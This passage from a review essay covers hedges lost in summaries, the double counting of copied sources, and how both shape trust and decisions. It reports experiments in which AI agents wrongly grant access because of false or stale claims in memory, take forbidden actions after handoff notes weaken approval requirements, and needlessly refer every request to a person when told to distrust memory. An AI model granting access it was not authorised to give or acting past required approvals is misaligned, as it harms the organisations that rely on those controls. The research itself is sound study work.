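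Researchers made this mistake with one another's papers long before language models. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations behind a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. According to this belief, beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscles and damages the tissue. A few laboratory studies supported it. Later papers cited those studies, and then one another, but mostly left out studies with contrary results. Some cited a hypothesis as if it were a finding. Anyone who judged the belief by the number of papers endorsing it would have counted the same few experiments many times.

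Ma and colleagues include the same error in their list of risks for teams of agents. In their example, three departments approve a purchase after looking at the same dashboard, but the final record lists three independent confirmations. They define this risk but don't test it.

### Whether models recognize copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested it with news, where copying is common. In a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, their program found that 18.9 percent had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of this copying came from news agencies, shared owners and syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the matching copies.

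The experiment used invented people and outlets so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Four models read reports of false claims and answered whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of the 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
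| Three identical, from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three worded differently, from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three identical, with a table of original sources | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Three worded differently, with a note that they are rewrites | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

With three reprints, the two small models, Llama and phi4, accepted most of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they were responding to the reports rather than to any sign of whether the claims were true. With ten reprints, acceptance fell to 44 percent for Llama and 50 percent for phi4.

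Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so extra copies could have little effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that consistently used information about sources. A plain table showing that three identical reports came from the same wire story cut its acceptance from 76 to 1 percent, without any instruction about what to conclude. Telling phi4 or Llama that the reports came from one source made no significant difference. Provenance can therefore prevent double counting, but only if the model receives it and uses it.

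Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of the claims when the three reports were identical and all of the claims when the wording differed. The increase would make sense if different wording meant separate reporting, but models reword whatever they summarize. Two summaries of one trial will therefore usually differ in wording and seem more convincing than identical copies.

Rewording also defeats ordinary copy-detection software. The program that Metales and colleagues used matched 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. A second test checked how many of the people, places and organizations in a report were missing from an earlier, similar one. It separated the models' rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognized only 17 percent of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source.

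Even so, removing the copies that software can detect helps a good deal. The team inserted invented claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60 percent to 9 percent for plain copies and 14 percent for rewrites, but only to 34 percent for rewrites that also contained invented details. The filter also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

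These models are old or small, and a current leading model might be harder to fool. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a somewhat more encouraging result, that most of the models it tested are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. It adds that agents sharing a model family, a document collection or an earlier agent's output may offer much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

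A system can also be told to check whether its sources depend on each other. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model judge to ignore the number of websites and trace each source's support to its origin. An experiment reported by two newspapers counts once, while two experiments count twice even if the same newspaper reports both. This is the right check for Drug X, but it works only if the documents still name the trial.

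### When the sources disagree

Double counting does more harm when the evidence is divided. Suppose the Lindqvist trial favours Drug X with a likelihood ratio of 4, and an equally good trial points the other way with a ratio of 1/4. Together they leave the odds at 1 to 1. If a model reads two summaries of the Lindqvist trial and one of the other, and counts each as a separate trial, it gets 4 × 4 × 1/4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent instead of 50.

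A model can also settle a disagreement by dropping one side. In the discount scenario, the customer record and the deal summary conflicted in 50 runs, usually because one sounded closer to an approval. The agent that combined them took the more definite version 41 times and the less definite one 9 times, and never reported the contradiction. When Ma and colleagues told agents to prefer the less definite version, the number of wrong emails fell from 9 to 5 in 30 runs, without reducing the number sent. That rule suits cases where the cautious version is true by design. Applied everywhere, it would weaken well-supported claims whenever one source stated them too cautiously. Reporting both versions is safer, and Guan's news summaries did so more often when the evidence was organized into clusters of claims.

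Reporting that sources disagree leaves out how the evidence is balanced. "Studies disagree" can describe trials split five to five or nine to one. A prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting documents, has the same problem. It asks for a balanced report but recommends phrases such as "some sources suggest", which could mean one source in ten or nine. Giving the number of trials on each side, rather than the number of articles, would add only a few words to a summary.

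Some apparent disagreements aren't real. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) sorts sets of studies into four groups, and warns against vague hedging when a judgment about the quality of the studies is possible. Applied to Drug X, the groups would be:

- compatible findings, such as two trials in adults that both found fewer relapses
- apparent conflicts that the study conditions explain, such as a benefit in adults and none in teenagers
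- substantive conflicts, such as opposite results from two similar trials in adults
- insufficient evidence, such as trials that measured sleep but not relapse.

Compression can make compatible studies appear to conflict. If summaries of a trial in adults and a trial in teenagers omit the populations, the findings may be reduced to "Drug X reduces relapse" and "Drug X does not reduce relapse". A model that merges these lines has to choose one or call the evidence mixed, although both findings could be correct for the people studied.

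## How lost hedges and sources change decisions

A lost hedge does harm when it changes what someone does. Take a clinician who must decide whether to give a patient antibiotics for pneumonia. Let p be the probability that the patient has it, B the benefit of treating someone who does, and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't, measured on the same scale. Treatment does more good than harm on average when

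pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H/(H + B).

Suppose treating a patient who doesn't have pneumonia does 2 units of harm (H) and treating one who does brings 3 units of benefit (B). Treatment is then worthwhile when the chance of pneumonia is above 40 percent. Suppose also that the clinician takes "possible pneumonia" to mean a 30 percent chance and "pneumonia" to mean 95 percent. The clinician would wait or order another test after reading the original note, but would treat the patient after reading a summary that left out "possible". If 30 percent is the right figure, treating does an average net harm of 0.5 units per patient (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3).

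The same lost word can also make no difference. For a more dangerous disease, with H at 1 and B at 9, the threshold is 10 percent, and the clinician would treat on either reading. Leaving the disease out of the summary would be a worse error, since it could bring the clinician's estimate below 10 percent. The rate at which models drop hedges from clinical notes therefore can't show how many treatments would change, because that also depends on how readers interpret the words and where their thresholds lie.

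### Hedges in chatbot answers

Most experiments on people use chatbots that express doubt about their own answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found the same broad pattern in several languages. Its participants saw only a question and the opening words of an answer, so they had little except the wording to judge by.

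In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them had help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and everyone could also look things up. For two of the groups, half of the engine's answers contained a hedge, whether or not the answer was right.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
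|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "There is uncertainty, but it seems..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but it seems..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge had a statistically significant effect. People who saw it were about as accurate on the engine's unhedged answers (73.6 percent) as on its hedged ones (75.7 percent), so a few hedges may have made them more careful with all the answers. The impersonal hedge is closer to the wording of scientific and medical text, so its weaker effect may better indicate what happens when a "may" is dropped.

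In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants estimated the probability that a model's answer was right. Their estimates rose as the wording in the answer changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised the estimates but did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

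The researchers then used these data to simulate a system whose wording matched the model's confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated, but their own answers did not become more accurate. People mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. An accurate hedge is more useful to a reader who has another option, such as ordering a test.

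How a system displays uncertainty also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers that were wrong half the time, with either one of three displays of the model's uncertainty or no display.

- Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent.
- A single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers.
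- A diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning also lowered their confidence, and it reduced the share of answers for which they opened a link from 56 to 32 percent.

None of the displays improved accuracy. The size of the drop in link clicks is unclear, because the paper gives much lower rates for the diagram group (12 and 20 percent) when it separates right answers from wrong ones. Still, a display meant to encourage caution seems to have replaced some checking. The scores came from the model itself, and models are often overconfident when wrong.

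In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

### Trust in citations

A reader who opens a citation can find a hedge that the summary dropped. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how often people check citations. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot anything and rate their trust in each answer. Some answers came with one or five links from a web search, and others with links taken at random from other people's questions.

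People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations didn't raise trust more than one did. People checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10 percent. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, since doubtful people have more reason to check.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) found similarly low click rates on nine real systems. Participants had to judge whether the answers were accurate, but they clicked on only about 12 percent of the references on ChatGPT, the system where they used references most. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. The study had only 12 participants, all undergraduates.

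People check sources more often when they have to give a correct answer themselves. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened links for about a third of the medical answers. Even at that rate, if a summary changed "may reduce" to "reduces", most readers would not see the original wording.

Citations can also raise trust when they are invalid. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults AI search answers on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. Adding references increased trust by about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, however, random links led to less trust than valid ones, perhaps because a link to an unrelated subject is easier to spot than an invented one on the right subject.

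However, sources can improve decisions, which trust ratings do not measure. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from an AI. They relied less on its wrong answers when it provided sources. Explanations were less useful because they increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

A smaller study in the same paper, with 16 people using ChatGPT, suggests that checking sources helped people reject wrong answers. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

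### Readers of evidence summaries

These experiments are indirect evidence about summaries. A chatbot's "I'm not sure" gives readers a reason to doubt the chatbot, whereas "may" in a summary of a trial gives them a reason to doubt the evidence, even if the summary is good. A reader who sees "Drug X reduces relapse" also may have no wrong answer to catch, because the drug might well work.

Two studies from earlier sections come closer to measuring effects on decisions, though neither measured what readers decided. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, readers judged hedged findings to be slightly less credible and less widely applicable than generic ones. The trial of Cochrane summaries tested what readers understood.

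The experiments covered here also lack direct evidence about clinicians. Both medical studies tested members of the public, and nobody compared a faithful summary with one that had lost its hedges. A better test would give clinicians the same case with either "possible pneumonia" or "pneumonia" in the summary, and record whether they treated, tested or waited. Losing the hedge could affect clinicians less than the public, since clinicians can examine the patient and open the original report. It could also affect them more if they have little time and are used to relying on notes.

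### Agents that act on stored claims

Software agents are easier to test because a researcher can change one phrase and hold everything else constant. Kwon did this in *Manufactured Confidence* with an invented office where an agent can grant a request for access, deny it or pass it to a person. Alice is only a "viewer", but the agent's memory contains the false claim that she is an administrator.

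The table shows the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted, depending on how the memory presented the claim.

| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, credited to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, credited to an official record | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
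| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "A user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated 81 percent comes from the mix of requests in the test and doesn't measure how much each model trusted the claim. The main result is that hedging the claim, instead of stating it flatly, stopped most or all of the wrong decisions. Naming a source made almost no difference except with Haiku.

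Conversely, when Alice was an administrator but the memory described her as a viewer without any hedge, the three models tested refused all of her legitimate requests.

Some hedges had little effect. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like a flat statement, and Llama came close. GPT-4o mini's and Llama's explanations for granting requests never treated "reportedly" as a reason for doubt, even when they repeated the word. Sonnet's explanations mentioned the doubt in 18 of 19 cases, but it granted the requests anyway. A summary that changed "rumor has it" to "reportedly" would still contain a hedge but lose most of the original's effect. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in a further test, discounted nearly all hearsay of this kind.

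The rates are exact for these constructed scenarios, but they don't measure how often such errors happen in real offices. The agent also had only its memory to rely on. Kwon acknowledges that a real company might intend to grant access based on a stored role, in which case the mistake would be in the record.

#### An outdated remark

The false claim can arise without bad intentions. In the conversations described in the previous section, two memory products stored a passing remark about Alice's promotion as fact and kept it after she had lost the role. Kwon then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide 16 requests using each product's memories, and it wrongly granted 11 with mem0 and 12 with LangMem. When a later message in the same conversation corrected the remark, the model wrongly granted none.

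#### An "unverified" label

An obvious remedy is to leave the stored claim unchanged and attach a warning that nobody has verified it. In a separate test of the access agent, the warning cut the rate of wrong grants from 77 percent to 18 percent for Sonnet and 33 percent for Haiku. It hardly helped Llama, whose rate was still 71 percent, and did not help GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

Kwon explains this by saying that a model can ignore a label next to a confident sentence more easily than doubt inside the sentence. That explanation fits "probably" better than "recorded but never verified", which is much like a label yet stopped nearly every wrong grant in the first test. Small differences in wording or layout seem to matter a great deal, so a developer would need to test the exact label with the exact model.

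#### A second source

Adding a second source worked better. Kwon gave three models the false memory along with a staff directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer. All three made the right decision every time without passing any requests to a person, even when the memory was a flat statement with no warning attached.

The directory was correct by design, so the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is also out of date. It does show that provenance was useful to the agent when it could settle the question by consulting the source. Just naming a source in a sentence had little effect.

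### Judging a video from its transcript

Compression can also affect a decision by removing signs that the source is unreliable. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a model classify 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health as real or fake. One of the researchers had labelled ten of the videos real and 64 fake, where "fake" meant that a video contained false or misleading claims that could harm viewers. The model received each video's title and description, along with either the full transcript or one of three shortened versions.

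| Transcript | Fake videos missed, of 64 | Real videos called fake, of 10 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 6 | 90.5% |
| Summary | 32 | 2 | 54.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 14 | 3 | 77.0% |
| Extracted medical sentences | 9 | 4 | 82.4% |

Given summaries, the model missed half of the fake videos, but it mislabeled only two real videos as fake, down from six with the full transcripts. With the transcripts, it called 69 of the 74 videos fake, which scores well when most of the videos are fake.

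Averaging accuracy on fake and real videos, with equal weight for each group, gives 69 percent for the full transcripts, 65 for the summaries, 73 for the extracted sentences and 74 for the retrieved passages. By this measure, extracting sentences and retrieving passages did no harm and may have helped, although with only ten real videos the differences could easily be chance. The loss from summaries is clearer if the purpose is to catch dangerous videos.

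Lost hedges alone don't explain the errors. The summaries contained fewer tentative words than the transcripts, but also fewer words expressing certainty. They dropped conversational doubt, such as "maybe" and "I feel that", and used formal phrases such as "it is considered that" slightly more often. They also used less emotional language and more institutional and technical terms. These changes may have made a rambling personal talk resemble a medical article, but the researchers did not test whether the changes caused the errors. The summaries came from a small version of Qwen2, and a stronger model might preserve more of the original tone.

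### Requirements that turn into suggestions

Besides making doubtful claims sound firm, a summary can weaken instructions. If a reviewer writes "do not send this file until security approves it", a summary might say only that security approval is pending. The next agent would know that approval is pending but may no longer treat that as a reason to stop.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this in invented office tasks. One agent reviewed a request that lacked a required approval, another wrote a handoff note, and a third chose an action using the note without seeing the full policy. The reviewer correctly identified the problem in all 1,296 runs. The table shows how often the note weakened or lost the requirement, and how often the third agent chose the forbidden action.

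| Type of handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compression that kept the record's structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Requirement absorbed into a plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compression over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In separate tests, light summarizing and compression that kept the record's structure each weakened about a quarter of the requirements, but neither led to any forbidden actions. Repeated compression damaged more of the notes, but the worst results for actions came from notes that left the approval for someone else to sort out.

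Restoring the lost information stopped agents from taking forbidden actions. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoff notes, nearly all of them damaged, and added four items: an instruction to stop, the missing condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero. In a related test, adding only the instruction to stop also brought the rate to zero. Adding only the missing condition left it at 73.4 percent, so the agents also needed to know what the missing approval meant for their next step.

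Telling the third agent to check for authorization also cut forbidden actions to 1.6 percent, even though the damaged notes were unchanged. But a later agent that read such a note without that instruction could still take a forbidden action.

The rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work. The researchers designed several of the handoffs to make the requirement harder to preserve, and the third agent had instructions not to treat a mere caveat as a reason to stop. If it went ahead after a note had turned the requirement into a caveat, it was partly following those instructions.

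### The cost of too much hedging

Adding hedges can also lead to bad decisions, because readers may doubt things that are true. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, impersonal hedges raised people's accuracy from 33 to 48 percent when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95 to 83 percent when the AI was right. Overall accuracy rose slightly because the AI was wrong half the time. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points. First-person hedges lowered accuracy less when the AI was right, but people who saw them were less willing to use the system.

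Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertain passages made people less trusting of search answers and less willing to share them. People also clicked less and spent less time on the results, so the highlighting did not prompt more checking. They write in the abstract that showing the AI's confidence reduced trust whether that confidence was high or low. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because no participants saw high-confidence highlighting alone. They saw either low-confidence highlighting alone or a mixture of the two.

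General warnings also can't help people choose which answers to rely on, because they apply to every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of health chatbots lowered people's trust but left them just as confident that they knew when to rely on one.

Too much doubt kept Kwon's agents from making decisions. When the instructions said not to trust the memory, the access agents made no wrong grants, but they passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. With the milder "unverified" label, the rate of needless referrals ranged from zero with Qwen to 74 percent with Haiku.

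Keeping only the doubt in the source avoided much of this problem. Kwon changed the memory-extraction prompt to keep hedges from the conversation. For hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45 to 10 percent, while referrals rose from 35 to 70 percent. Firm statements stayed firm, and the agents acted on them correctly without any referrals.

In medicine too, adding an unneeded hedge can do more harm than dropping a needed one. With the 40 percent threshold for treating pneumonia, if a lost hedge leads a clinician to treat a patient whose true chance is 30 percent, the average harm is 0.5 units. If the true chance is 95 percent, but a summary adds "possible" and the clinician reads it as 30 percent and doesn't treat, the average harm is 2.75 units (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 2), more than five times as much.
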